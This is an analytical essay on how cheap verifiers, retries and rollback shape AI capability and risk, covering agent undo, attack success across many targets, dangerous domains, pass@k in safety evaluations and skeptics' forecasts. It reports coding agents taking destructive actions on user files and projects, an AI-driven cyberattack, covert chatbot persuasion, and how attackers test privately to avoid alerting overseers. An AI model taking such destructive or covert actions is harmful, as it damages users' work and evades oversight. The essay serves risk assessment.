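Whether an action is irreversible depends partly on the surrounding software. *Revisable by Design* (2026) distinguishes an agent's context, which software can always cut back to an earlier point, from the outside world, which it can restore only partly. *AgentRewind* (2026) describes a system that saves the agent's context and environment at checkpoints. After a failure, the system restores both but keeps a record of what went wrong, so that the next attempt doesn't repeat the mistake.

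Having an undo command isn't enough. *Can You Undo It?* (2026) sets out further requirements:

- The system has saved the earlier state.
- The agent has authority to restore it.
- Someone has verified that the recovery works.
- Restoring it won't destroy later work.
- The action has had no irreversible effects elsewhere.

Restoring a database from yesterday's backup could erase today's orders, and it wouldn't recall emails customers have already received. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that run continuously, found that rollback was the rarest capability it examined, and that the ability to undo outside effects, such as payments, was rarer still.

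An approval step lets reviewers reject an action before it happens, as they could any other candidate. Railway, for instance, lets users collect proposed changes, review them together and discard any they don't want before anything takes effect. If reviewers in the 20-step example stopped nine out of ten irreparable mistakes, the irreparable share would fall from 10% to 1%, and the agent would complete the task 99% of the time instead of 90%. Reviewers might catch fewer, especially if they had to approve hundreds of routine actions.

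A model can make its mistakes in a simulator during training and then need only one attempt at the real task. OpenAI found that its coding models were more likely to attempt destructive actions when a user had edited the same files, so when it trained GPT-5.3-Codex, it simulated a user who made conflicting edits and rewarded the model for leaving those edits alone. A later model, GPT-6 Astra, was significantly less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to take potentially destructive actions in OpenAI's tests of realistic browsing and office work.

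This depends on how closely the simulator matches reality. *SABER* (2026), a benchmark that tests whether coding agents avoid damaging a project, uses isolated copies of project workspaces. Its developers acknowledge that these don't fully reproduce production systems, which may have many users, complex permissions and long-running services. The PocketOS deletion involved a misplaced access token and an old interface with no undo, details that a simplified copy could easily leave out.

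### Many independent targets

Someone who can't retry on one target may still be able to try another. Suppose an attack has a 1 in 1,000 chance of working on any target, and the attacker needs only one success. Across 5,000 independent targets, the chance of at least one success is about 99%, even if each failure rules out another attempt on that target.

That calculation assumes that failures don't warn the remaining targets. If each failure has a 1% chance of raising an alarm that ends the whole campaign, the chance of a success before the alarm falls to 9%, however many targets there are. The formula is the same as for irreparable failures, with the alarm replacing the irreparable failure. If an alarm protects only the target that raised it, the attacker keeps most of the advantage.

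A company that supplies an attacker's model may be able to spot a pattern across attempts that individual victims can't see. In November 2025, Anthropic said it had disrupted the first documented large-scale cyberattack carried out mainly by AI (Smith, 2025). This oversight is harder when attackers run an open model on their own computers, because no supplier is watching the attempts.

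## Which dangerous tasks have a cheap verifier

Someone can accept all the results so far and still doubt that they say much about catastrophe. The skeptical argument goes roughly like this:

1. AI's strongest results depend on cheap verifiers.
2. Tasks that could lead to a catastrophe don't have cheap verifiers.
3. Skill at checkable tasks carries over poorly to uncheckable ones.
4. So AI's strongest results say little about how dangerous it is.

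Skeptics often assume, without saying so, that reasoning learned on problems with answer keys doesn't fully carry over to problems without them. Their argument fails without this assumption, because a model might reason just as well on both.

AI models still depend on verifiers, but some of that dependence has moved from choosing answers to training. In 2022, AlphaCode needed tests to choose among a million programs. By late 2026, the best models could solve olympiad problems in one attempt without an outside check, but they had learned to do so partly from answers that passed a check during training.

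Only some dangerous tasks have cheap verifiers. For an attacker, a verifier is cheap if each test uses few resources, gives a quick and reliable answer, and doesn't alert anyone. The risk of alerting someone doesn't arise in mathematics.

### Software attack

An attack on a program usually has an obvious result, such as a crash. Evaluators imitate this with capture-the-flag exercises, in which the model has to retrieve a secret string, the flag, hidden in a practice system. Nobody can guess a long random flag, so false positives are rare unless the model finds the flag by cheating. An attacker who has a copy of the target software can also test attacks on it in private.

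OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra on two benchmarks in which a model must turn known software flaws into working attacks. With its production safeguards off, the model scored 42.4% on ExploitGym and 100% on ExploitBench, where GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 78.5%. OpenAI concluded that the model meets the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity in OpenAI's safety framework. The same skill helps defenders find and fix flaws.

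So the claim that dangerous tasks lack cheap verifiers is false for this part of an attack. It is more plausible for the rest, because a flag doesn't measure whether an intruder would stay unnoticed in a real company, and an attempt on a live target can raise an alarm. A skeptic could also reply that most attacks on software are recoverable and so aren't catastrophes, but that limits the argument to catastrophes, and it then gives no reassurance about harm that is serious but recoverable.

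### Cryptanalysis

Codebreaking has an even better check. If someone claims to have recovered a secret key, anyone with a message encrypted under it can try the key. A claim about a whole family of codes needs a proof, which Lean can check.

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography, which is meant to resist quantum computers. Its security depends on how hard it is to solve problems about regular grids of points in many dimensions. An internal Claude model found the results, and the proofs are machine-checked. *AI "encryption-breaking" discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (The Record, 2026) reports that one paper describes a new attack and three support the security of some lattice systems.

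The attack is a quantum algorithm that solves certain structured-lattice problems in quasi-polynomial time, so the number of steps grows faster than any fixed power of the problem's size n but far more slowly than an exponential. For example, suppose an exponential method takes 2^n steps and a quasi-polynomial one takes 2^((log₂n)²). At n = 1,024, the first takes 2^1024 steps and the second takes 2^100, which is vastly fewer but still far too many to run.

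Lean can't check whether such a result threatens anyone. A panel of cryptographers assessed the threat in *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) and found that the attack doesn't break the US standards ML-KEM and ML-DSA, though they expect it to improve. Generate-and-test therefore works very well for finding attacks of this kind, but people still have to judge their implications. In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI said they had restricted access to weaknesses their models had found and were adding safeguards against their models helping to develop new attacks.

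### Biology

Axios' *GPT-5 demonstrates ability to do novel lab work* (2025) describes AI's gains in biology as slower than in mathematics or physics because progress in biology depends on laboratory work. The best recent measurement concerns proteins that attach to a chosen target. Finding such a protein is a common first step towards a medicine.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, published in November 2026, describes laboratory tests of small proteins designed by GPT-6.2. Of the 322 designs tested, 35 (10.9%) bound their targets. *OpenAI Says GPT-6 Can Design Proteins* (Faisal, 2026) reports that one target accounted for 18 of these successes and another for only one. If OpenAI divided the designs evenly among the five targets, the hit rates ranged from about 28% to under 2%.

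GPT-6.2 proposed the shapes, a specialised model supplied the amino-acid sequences, and two others filtered the candidates before anyone made them. Those filters are a cheap verifier, and the experiment measured how good it was. Every candidate tested in the laboratory had passed the filters, but about 89% didn't detectably bind. The ceiling formula implies that running the same generator and filters for longer would produce more candidates but wouldn't make each one more likely to work.

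*OpenAI称GPT-6可独立设计蛋白质结构，实验成功率仍落后于专用模型* (凤凰网, 2026) compares the 10.9% with the 19% that the developers of RFdiffusion, a specialised design program, originally reported. The comparison is rough because these were separate experiments. GPT-6 did better on easier tasks. When it redesigned the binding loops of six small antibodies, 128 of 182 versions bound. On a purely computational benchmark, OpenAI's newest internal model scored 43.7% and RFdiffusion 27.8%, but nobody has yet confirmed that lead in a laboratory.

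In *Generative design of novel bacteriophages with genome language models*, King, Driscoll and colleagues (2025) tested about 300 whole AI-designed genomes for a phage, a virus that infects bacteria. Sixteen of them, about 5%, produced working viruses.

Success rates of 5% or 11% are high enough for generate-and-test, because a laboratory can test hundreds of candidates in a batch. The bigger obstacle is that a test may not measure the property that matters. OpenAI tested for binding, and Faisal points out that the company published no data on potency or toxicity. Phages are unusually easy to test because researchers can watch them kill bacteria in a dish. Nobody can test a pathogen's effect on a human population without causing the harm, and laboratory substitutes are imperfect. The skeptical claim is therefore much stronger for biological catastrophe than for software, though better computational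 filters would weaken it.

### Persuasion

Someone who wants to change people's behaviour can check whether they succeeded by counting donations or surveying opinions. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026), a study from UK AISI and Oxford, used this kind of measure and found that AI out-persuaded debate champions and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations.

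People's responses vary so much that comparing similarly persuasive messages requires many people. By the usual statistical standards, an experimenter needs about 60 people per message to distinguish one that persuades 10% of people from one that persuades 30%, and about 15,000 per message to distinguish 10% from 11%. A large platform could run such a test, but most would-be manipulators couldn't run it for thousands of candidate messages, and some of the people they approached might report them.

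Slow or hidden effects are harder still to measure. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) had a chatbot covertly argue against users' views on an economic policy whenever the topic came up. After eight weeks, users' opinions had moved by the equivalent of one percentage point, compared with 21 points after a single openly persuasive conversation. Persuasion has a usable verifier for large, immediate effects but a poor one for the gradual manipulation that people may fear more.

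### AI research

AI research is on lists of dangerous capabilities because AI systems that improve AI might advance faster than people can oversee them. Some of this work is very easy to check. For example, a researcher who changes how a model is trained can measure the model's errors on data it hasn't seen.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) used eight such tasks to measure how well models choose experiments. The model being tested describes an experiment, a fixed coding agent runs it and reports the result, and the model then designs the next one. The model has 40 hours on one H100 chip. At least two of 24 recruited experts attempted each task under the same conditions, and the best expert attempt set the standard.

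The measure divides the computing the expert needed to reach a score by the computing the model needed to reach the same score. If the expert used 20 hours of computing and the model used 10, the ratio is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 2.3, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37. The best models' ratio has doubled about every three months since December 2025. Their final scores, regardless of how much computing they used, doubled only every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration.

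When Jaffe and Sherburn put their trend into an existing forecasting model, the estimated probability of runaway progress driven purely by better choice of experiments rose from 51% to 88%. That calculation assumes the ratio would hold for frontier research, but they deliberately chose tasks that are easy to verify and give quick feedback. The 88% estimate, like the skeptical argument, therefore depends on whether results from such tasks carry over to frontier research.

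Choosing what to work on has no comparable measure of success. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked experienced AI safety researchers to score research proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6, discuss their disagreements and revise their scores. They kept 92 pairs of proposals for which researchers had reported strong confidence. Claude Fable 5 picked the preferred proposal in 60% of the pairs, compared with an estimated 77% for human researchers. With only 92 pairs, the margin of error is about 10 percentage points either way, so the model's result was barely distinguishable from chance.

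A judge this weak is of little use for selection. Suppose a system runs a knockout tournament among eight proposals, and the judge has the same chance of recognising the best one in each round. The best proposal wins 22% of the time if the judge is 60% accurate and 46% of the time if it is 77% accurate, compared with 12.5% for picking at random.

These accuracies measure agreement with experts, who can also be wrong. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) describes an example with older models, in which reviewers judged a language model's research ideas more novel than researchers' own. When experts carried out both kinds of idea, the model's advantage disappeared and reviewers rated the human projects higher.

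### Long strategic plans

There is no quick, easy way to verify a plan to gain lasting power over an institution. Its outcome can be observed only once, perhaps after years, and depends on opponents who adapt. A model could simulate those opponents, but there are too few comparable cases to measure how often the simulation is wrong.

Some steps in such a plan can have good checks even when the whole plan doesn't. Suppose a plan has ten steps, and practice makes eight of them practically certain to succeed. If the other two each have a 30% chance, the plan works about 9% of the time. Better verifiers for the eight easy steps can't raise that figure. But once verifiers have helped make those eight steps reliable, a person or AI with unusually good judgment about the other two could get much further than before.

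### Comparing the domains

These ratings are rough, and they describe the test available to the person or system attempting the task.

| Domain | Cost of a test | Delay | Error | Visibility to others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software attack | Low | Seconds to hours | Very low for a crash or flag | None on a private copy, high on a live target |
| Cryptanalysis | Low for a key, higher for a long proof | Seconds to hours | Almost none | None |
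| Biology | High | Days to months | Moderate for binding, high for effects on people | Some, through suppliers and laboratory staff |
| Persuasion | Moderate | Minutes to weeks | High for small effects | High, since people see the messages |
| AI experiments | Moderate | Hours to days | Low if the score can't be gamed | Some, to whoever supplies the computing |
| Choice of research question | High | Months to years | High | Varies |
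| Long strategic plans | Very high | Years | Unknown | Usually high |

The claim that dangerous tasks lack cheap verifiers is false for the first two rows of the table and true for the last two. Tests in biology and persuasion are slow or public, which also gives other people a chance to notice and intervene. An attacker can test against a private copy of the software, where nobody else can see the attempts or stop them.

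### Does skill carry over to uncheckable tasks?

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) argue in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* that there is a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. They take AI's potential to transform society seriously, so they aren't claiming that AI is weak in general.

Their main evidence is an experiment by Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* The researchers gave the central questions of two unpublished conference papers to agents running Claude Opus 4.8. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for model use and further money for computing. The papers' original authors reviewed the agents' work and gave it overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

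The agents completed all the engineering without help and proposed directions close to the human authors' own. But they tested their ideas on small or artificial datasets and presented the weak negative results as findings. They gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half of the model budget unspent.

A missing verifier explains only part of this failure. The agents sent their drafts to AI reviewers, which never recommended acceptance in dozens of rounds and raised many of the problems that human reviewers later found. The AI reviewers' verdict was right, but the agents responded by adding caveats and couldn't produce a draft that deserved acceptance. This supports the skeptics' view that carry-over is poor, but it suggests that a better judge alone wouldn't fix the problem.

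The experiment is limited because it covered only two papers, the reviewers knew an AI had written what they were reading, and stronger models have since come out. A repeat of one task with GPT-5.6 Sol in a different agent program failed in nearly all the same ways, so the choice of software probably didn't cause the failures.

Other tests also find that judgment lags behind execution, but they differ on where. Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, compared models with the published work of a leading political scientist. The newest models designed better studies but mostly failed to choose better questions. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compared more than 90,000 AI proposals with what research communities went on to publish and found nearly the reverse, with models better at finding a community's general directions than at turning them into the concrete approaches it pursued.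 That benchmark rewards resemblance to human papers, so a better approach that nobody had tried would score lower. Hall and Myers's comparison is closer to a test of quality, which is harder to measure.

Developers can try to train the missing verifier. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026) describes a judge trained on 700,000 pairs of papers matched by citation data. The judge outperformed GPT-5.2 at judging potential impact, and a generator trained with it proposed ideas with higher predicted impact. But citations partly reflect fashion, and high predicted impact doesn't show that an idea will lead to a discovery.

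Reviewers' scores are another possible source of labels. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses them to test whether models can recognise sound proposals among 1,099 reconstructed from conference submissions. These labels are very noisy. Kirgis and colleagues note that when the NeurIPS conference had two committees review the same papers, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions.

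That noise also means that repeated attempts raise the chance of acceptance. If reviewers accept 5% of bad papers, a developer who submits 20 of them has a 64% chance of at least one acceptance. A developer who announces the success without mentioning the other 19 papers is reporting pass@20 as if it were pass@1.

A rubric, or list of marking criteria, gives a judge more information. Giannone and colleagues used expert criteria to guide small models as they answered difficult clinical questions, and scores improved by up to 26.5%. The benchmark also grades answers against expert criteria, so part of this gain is like that of a student who sees the marking scheme before an exam. Their method for choosing engineering designs used only the model's own uncertainty, without expert criteria, and improved on a single attempt by 20%.

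A tool that does well on a substitute test can also perform poorly in use. *AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) cites a sepsis prediction tool that did well in internal validation but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals.

Persuasion is the best evidence against the skeptics because it shows that a model can become extremely good at a task without a verifier that is easy to run. No program can check whether an argument will move someone, yet AI beat debate champions at persuading people. Models may have learned to persuade from the huge amount of human argument in their training text, so this result doesn't show that skill at mathematics carries over to other tasks.

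There is good evidence of a gap in research ability, but less evidence that it is growing. Showing growth requires giving the same open-ended test to successive models, as Kapoor and colleagues plan to do. In a rerun of TASTE that Sarah Wang published in November 2026, two newer models scored near chance and one scored below it, while performance on checkable research tasks was rising quickly. This is an early hint of growth, but with 92 pairs it could be largely noise.

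### Best-of-several scores in safety evaluations

Safety evaluators usually want to measure the most a model can do, so that a low score is reassuring. OpenAI tests dangerous capabilities at the maximum reasoning effort to get an upper bound. It tests everyday safety, such as whether the model produces disallowed content, at the lowest effort setting, because that setting covers most use.

Giving the model several attempts and counting any success raises the bound further. Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 states k for each score, reporting about 100% at pass@30 on Cybench, a set of capture-the-flag exercises, and 66% at pass@1 on CyberGym, in which models try to reproduce known software flaws. The gap between these scores doesn't show how much harder CyberGym is, because even a 10% chance of success per attempt gives a 96% chance of at least one success in 30 attempts.

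A best-of-several score suits software attacks, where attackers can often check each result privately, but it exaggerates the danger of tasks where they can't. If a model gives 30 different answers to a laboratory question and one is right, a novice has no easy way to tell which. For such questions, it is better to measure how often the model is right when it gives only one answer, or how often the novice ends up with the right answer.

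Best-of-30 can also understate the danger, because an attacker may be able to make thousands of attempts, and a rare success usually won't appear in 30. Even if all 30 attempts fail, the true success rate per attempt could plausibly be as high as 10%. Calling the result an upper bound is therefore misleading unless the attacker has no more attempts and no better tools than the evaluator.

Refusals can hide ability too. SecureBio, an organisation that tests models for biological risk, found that Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5.4 refused between 35% and 90% of the questions in some of its tests but did very well on the rest. If a model refuses 60% of the questions and answers 80% of the others correctly, its raw score is 32%. Extra attempts help if the model refuses at random, but not if it refuses the same questions every time. OpenAI turned off the filters that normally block hazardous requests for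 the tests in SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, which removes one source of underestimation.

The model then scored higher on three of four knowledge benchmarks than any model SecureBio had tested before. These benchmarks are easy to grade because they have answer keys, but they test only knowledge that might help with a dangerous project, not the laboratory work. Raising k doesn't change this, because more attempts at a written question still don't test laboratory work.

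## How skeptics have credited systems that rely on a verifier

Skeptics of language models seldom deny that a system with a verifier has solved its problem, but they disagree with enthusiasts about which part of the system deserves the credit. Enthusiasts accuse them of discounting any success once someone identifies the verifier. Several skeptics published forecasts that can be used to test this accusation. Their advice on how to build such systems has held up much better than their claims about what a model could never do alone.

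### Plans that a program can check

Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, studies automated planning, in which a program must find a sequence of actions that leads from a starting state to a goal. In Blocksworld, a standard test, the actions move blocks between stacks but can't move a block that has another on top. A program called VAL checks a plan by following it step by step, and is an oracle verifier for a given set of rules.

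Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024) argue in *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* that language models can't plan or check plans by themselves, but are good at proposing plans for a program like VAL to check. Given one attempt at each of 600 Blocksworld problems, GPT-4 solved about 34%. It solved at most 4.3% in Mystery Blocksworld, a version that gives the actions and objects misleading names. The names make no difference to an ordinary planning program, so the researchers concluded that GPT-4 was mostly recalling plans that resembled its training data.

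In their LLM-Modulo design, the model proposes a plan, one or more checkers look for faults, and the system sends any faults back to the model for another try. With VAL as the checker and up to 15 rounds, the success rate reached 82% on Blocksworld and 70% on Logistics, a set of delivery problems, but only about 10% on Mystery Blocksworld. VAL was equally reliable on all three, but the model rarely proposed a workable plan for Mystery Blocksworld, which uses misleading names.

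Kambhampati and colleagues concede that a conventional planner can need far less computation on problems that can be stated formally. They see more use for LLM-Modulo on problems that are hard to state that way. On a travel-planning benchmark, the best earlier method using GPT-3.5-Turbo succeeded 0.7% of the time, and automated checkers raised that rate about sixfold.

### What GPT-4 gained from checking itself

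Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, tested whether GPT-4 could replace the outside checker. They gave it 100 problems of each of four kinds: the two versions of Blocksworld; the Game of 24, which involves making 24 from four numbers; and graph colouring, which involves colouring points so that no two connected points match.

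| Problems solved out of 100 | One answer | GPT-4 checks itself | Sound verifier replies only "wrong" | Sound verifier names the first error | Sound verifier, 15 fresh samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5 | 3 | 36 | 38 | 28 |
| Graph colouring | 16 | 2 | 38 | 37 | 40 |
| Blocksworld | 40 | 55 | 60 | 87 | 68 |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4 | 0 | 10 | 8 | 9 |

Self-checking did worse than a single answer on three of the four tasks. In separate tests, GPT-4 rejected 96% of correct colourings and 97% of correct Mystery plans, so the loop threw away right answers and ended with a later, worse one. Nvidia's olympiad system also rejected most correct proofs, but it kept them in the pool and could still submit them. Much of the drop in performance in the GPT-4 experiment therefore came from the design of the loop.

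Stechly and colleagues attribute most of the gain from a sound verifier to the model having enough guesses, because asking the same question 15 times did about as well as giving feedback. They underplay the exception of Blocksworld, where the model solved 87 problems with feedback that named the first error, compared with 68 with fresh samples, and where even self-checking helped.

In *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (2024), the same group (Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati) tested OpenAI's o1-preview, a model that reasons at length before it answers. They report that it solved 97.8% of the Blocksworld problems and 52.8% of the Mystery ones in a single attempt, without an outside checker. By 2026 Claude Opus 5 was writing perfect olympiad proofs without tools. "Can't plan" and "can't verify" were fair descriptions of GPT-4 on these tests, but wrong as claims about language models in general.

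Kambhampati and colleagues wrote that there was no reason to expect useful critiques from a model unless its training included corrections as well as correct answers. They also accepted that a model could in principle learn to verify plans if nobody insisted on a guarantee. The olympiad judges from DeepSeek and Nvidia later received this kind of training, though they still offer no guarantee.

### Chollet and the ARC puzzles

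François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, published the ARC puzzles (now called ARC-AGI-1) in 2019 to test how well a system handles unfamiliar tasks. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Chollet predicted that program search would win the first competition, in 2020, and it did, scoring 19%.

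In *Francois Chollet — Why the biggest AI models can't solve simple puzzles*, a June 2024 interview with Patel, Chollet doubted that a language model would score 80% on such puzzles within a year. If one did, he said, he would look at how it had done so, because training on millions of similar puzzles would still be memorisation. He said he would change his mind about language models if he saw many cases of a model adapting on the spot to a truly new task.

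The same month, Greenblatt (2024) reported in *Getting 50% (SoTA) on ARC-AGI with GPT-4o* solving half of a sample of 100 public test puzzles with about 8,000 Python programs per puzzle. GPT-4o wrote roughly 5,000 of them from scratch. The system then showed GPT-4o the outputs of the 12 most promising programs and collected about 3,000 revised versions. It could submit three answers, which it chose by taking the most common ones among the programs that reproduced all the example pairs. This is a fair use of a verifier, since the examples come with the puzzle.

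Each doubling of the number of samples added about 3 percentage points, and revision added far more. Greenblatt estimated that reaching 50% without revision would have taken 100,000 samples with the best prompt, or 1.5 million with the simplest one.

Greenblatt argued that three claims can't all be true:

1. Scoring 50% on ARC requires at least a little learning about each puzzle.
2. Picking from several thousand programs isn't learning.
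3. Language models never learn anything from their prompts.

Greenblatt rejected the third, because picking the best of 6,000 random Python programs would achieve nothing. The calculation in bits leads to the same conclusion, since a choice among 8,000 programs is only 13 bits of search, so GPT-4o must have done most of the work of finding the rule.

Knoop and Chollet treated this approach as brute force in *How to Beat ARC-AGI by Combining Deep Learning and Program Synthesis* (October 2024). Mike Knoop, who runs the ARC Prize competition with Chollet, said that beating ARC this way would take over 100 million programs per puzzle. He also said that search programs without a language model could already solve nearly half the puzzles in 2020. That is a good reason not to be too impressed by 50%, but those programs searched combinations of operations that people had written by hand, so their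 designers had supplied much of the knowledge.

The figure of 100 million is reasonable for GPT-4o. Greenblatt's method had scored 43% with 2,048 programs on another set of puzzles, and at 3 points per doubling it would reach 90% with about 100 million. But the estimate assumes that the generator stays the same, and the generator changed. In December, an early version of OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% with six samples per puzzle, at $26 per puzzle, and 87.5% with 1,024 samples, at $4,560 per puzzle. Most of the score came with the first six samples, and the 7.4 doublings from there to 1,024 added only about 1.6 points each.

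Within two months, Chollet went from saying that a language model "cannot adapt to the slightest amount of novelty" to writing, in ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), that o3 could adapt to tasks it had never encountered. He also wrote that o3's result wasn't just brute force, because no amount of extra computing would have got GPT-4 to the same score.

He attributed the improvement to search. He thought o3 probably explored many possible chains of reasoning, guided by a second model that evaluated them, much as AlphaZero explores chess moves. This explanation fits his October forecast that a language model guiding a program search would solve ARC, but he called it speculation because OpenAI hadn't explained how o3 worked.

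OpenAI had trained this version of o3 on three-quarters of the public training puzzles, which supports his original caution. Those puzzles exist for practice, but nobody had yet tested a version without that training to measure its effect. *Did OpenAI Just Solve Abstract Reasoning?* draws a different lesson from the year's ARC results, suggesting that training data and computing had worked better than built-in structure, as Sutton would have expected.

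By January 2026, Chollet, Knoop and colleagues had credited reasoning models with "non-zero fluid intelligence", meaning some ability to handle new problems (*ARC Prize 2025*, 2026). They also wrote that such models can reliably automate any task that the training data covers well and that provides verifiable feedback. This rule fits the mathematics and programming results of 2026, but it fits persuasion less well, because models became very good at persuasion without a verifier that was easy to run.

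Their view of the loop had changed too. In 2024 Knoop compared sampling and testing programs unfavourably with the way people solve the puzzles. In its review of the 2025 competition, ARC Prize (2025) declared that "refinement is intelligence". The two statements are compatible if what matters is learning from each failure rather than just sampling again, but Greenblatt's system had already gained 13 points by revising its failures.

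### A test that penalises extra attempts

ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, is a better test of whether success comes from retries. It puts an agent into small games without telling it the rules or the goal. The score compares the agent's action count with that of first-time human players, so trying everything lowers the score.

The best verified model scored 0.51% at launch and 7.78% in July. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% in September with a simple harness that carries forward only the notes the model selects. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 100% by December with a harness that also preserves its earlier reasoning. Neither harness supplies a program that checks the agent's ideas, so the agent has to test them by acting in the game, and each test uses up an action.

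The surrounding software still matters a great deal. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 improved when the software kept its earlier reasoning and condensed long conversations. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes Schema, a harness that has the model write each game's rules as a program, test the program against everything seen so far, and plan with it. On the public games, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.33% without Schema and 95.35% with it.

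Using the grader's scores raised the second figure a little, because any game that scored below 80 was run again at a higher reasoning setting and the better score counted. Even so, most of the difference must come from the harness. People designed the method, but the model wrote the programs that checked its own theories.

### Marcus and hybrid systems

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has long argued for neurosymbolic AI, which joins neural networks to programs that follow explicit rules. In *AlphaProof, AlphaGeometry, ChatGPT, and why the future of AI is neurosymbolic* (2024), he welcomed DeepMind's silver-medal olympiad result as a proof of concept. AlphaProof searches for proofs that Lean can check. In AlphaGeometry, a language model suggests ideas, such as adding a point to the diagram, and a symbolic engine derives what follows from them.

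Marcus could fairly claim to have recommended such systems in advance. He had argued for combining the two approaches in a 2001 book, and his 2023 paper with Doug Lenat proposed using a formal reasoner to check a language model's answers. He also criticised the new systems for relying on people to translate the problems, which he called "a kind of cheat".

In *Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations* (2024), Trinh and colleagues at DeepMind report that AlphaGeometry solved 25 of 30 problems and that its symbolic engine alone solved 14. When GPT-4 supplied the suggestions instead of the specially trained model, the total was 15. So the symbolic engine could solve nearly half the problems by itself, but the system needed a good generator to solve many more.

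Marcus also claimed that language models "literally can't sanity-check their own work" and that the approach had reached a plateau. A year later, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind won olympiad gold without Lean or any other tool, which shows that olympiad proofs don't need a symbolic checker. His case for hybrids is still strong for proofs that run to millions of lines, because those still need a program like Lean to check them.

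It is hard to say what would count against the broader thesis that hybrid systems will win. Scientific American calls the definition of neurosymbolic AI blurry. If running Python code is enough to qualify, almost every coding agent is a hybrid, and the thesis rules out little. In *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic*, Belle and Marcus still argue against relying on scale alone. A useful version of their claim would name a task and predict how far the score falls when the symbolic part is removed. The AlphaGeometry experiment instead removed or replaced the language model and kept the symbolic engine.

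### Counting the cost

Sayash Kapoor, Arvind Narayanan and their colleagues at Princeton made a more modest criticism in *AI Agents That Matter* (2024). They argued that accuracy means little without cost, because a system can often raise its score by calling the model more times. On HumanEval, they compared several elaborate agents with a simple method that asked GPT-4 again whenever its program failed the example tests, raising the temperature a little each time. The simple method was about as accurate as the best agent, and one of the agents, LATS, cost more than 50 times as much as the simple method.

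The same comparison would help with newer results. Chollet and colleagues report that a refinement harness raised Gemini 3 Pro's score on ARC-AGI-2, a harder set of puzzles, from 31% to 54%, while the cost per puzzle rose 38-fold, from $0.81 to $31. To learn how much the refinement itself contributed, someone would have to spend the same $31 per puzzle on independent attempts and choose among them with the same example pairs.

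Kapoor and Narayanan recommended a way to measure systems and didn't predict that models would fail, so later results without outside checkers don't contradict them. They didn't dismiss retries either, although their work with Stroebl showed how weak tests limit what retries can achieve. But cost comparisons soon go out of date. Greenblatt warned that a method costing ten times as much as human labour will probably cost far less within a few years, so a high price today should reassure us little about risk.

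### Why the whole system matters

How credit is divided between the model and the verifier mostly doesn't affect how useful or dangerous a system is on a particular task. If a system breaks into a hospital's network with its 500th piece of attack code, the harm is no smaller because a verifier rejected the first 499. Greenblatt expected language models to become far more capable with tools and supporting software. He worried that wrong predictions about their limits would lead people to underestimate the risks, and criticised Knoop for opposing SB 1047, a California AI safety bill, on the grounds that language models wouldn't scale.

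Dividing the credit between the model and the verifier helps predict how the system will do on a different task. VAL can't check a plan to win a price war, so the 82% on Blocksworld doesn't predict how well GPT-4 would plan for a price war. A skeptic can make this point without discounting the original success, but would be wrong to assume that the model will continue to need the verifier.

### Who gave credit in advance

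All of these skeptics expected systems with verifiers to succeed, so they were mostly not using the verifier as an excuse to discount successes after the fact. Kambhampati's group had tested a loop with VAL by 2023 and published the general design five months before AlphaProof. Chollet recommended guided program search before o3 appeared, and Marcus suggested formal vetting the year before DeepMind's silver medal.

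Some of the credit came after the systems had succeeded, as when Kambhampati and colleagues cited FunSearch and AlphaGeometry as being in the spirit of LLM-Modulo. Chollet's account of o3 is the clearest case of fitting a surprise into an existing theory, although he admitted that he had been surprised. Chess researchers who had hoped for a different kind of winner also objected, after Deep Blue's victory, that it had won only by brute force.

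The accusation is fairer when it concerns the model's share of the credit. Knoop concluded from the modest scores of GPT-4o and o1 that "o1 can't beat ARC" and that an outsider, not a commercial laboratory, would solve it. OpenAI's o3 passed 85% two months later, though at a cost far above the competition's limit. Outsiders eventually beat the harder ARC-AGI-2 within the competition's rules. Faisal reports that four teams passed 85% in 2026, with a top score of 91.25%.

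### Four questions for dividing the credit

Four questions would settle many of these arguments sooner:

1. **Who wrote the verifier?** If people wrote it, they deserve part of the credit, and the system can't move to a new field until somebody writes another. If the model wrote it, as o3 did when it tested its programs against slow, simple ones, that work belongs to the model.
2. **Is the verifier available in use?** ARC's example pairs are, but SWE-bench's hidden tests aren't.
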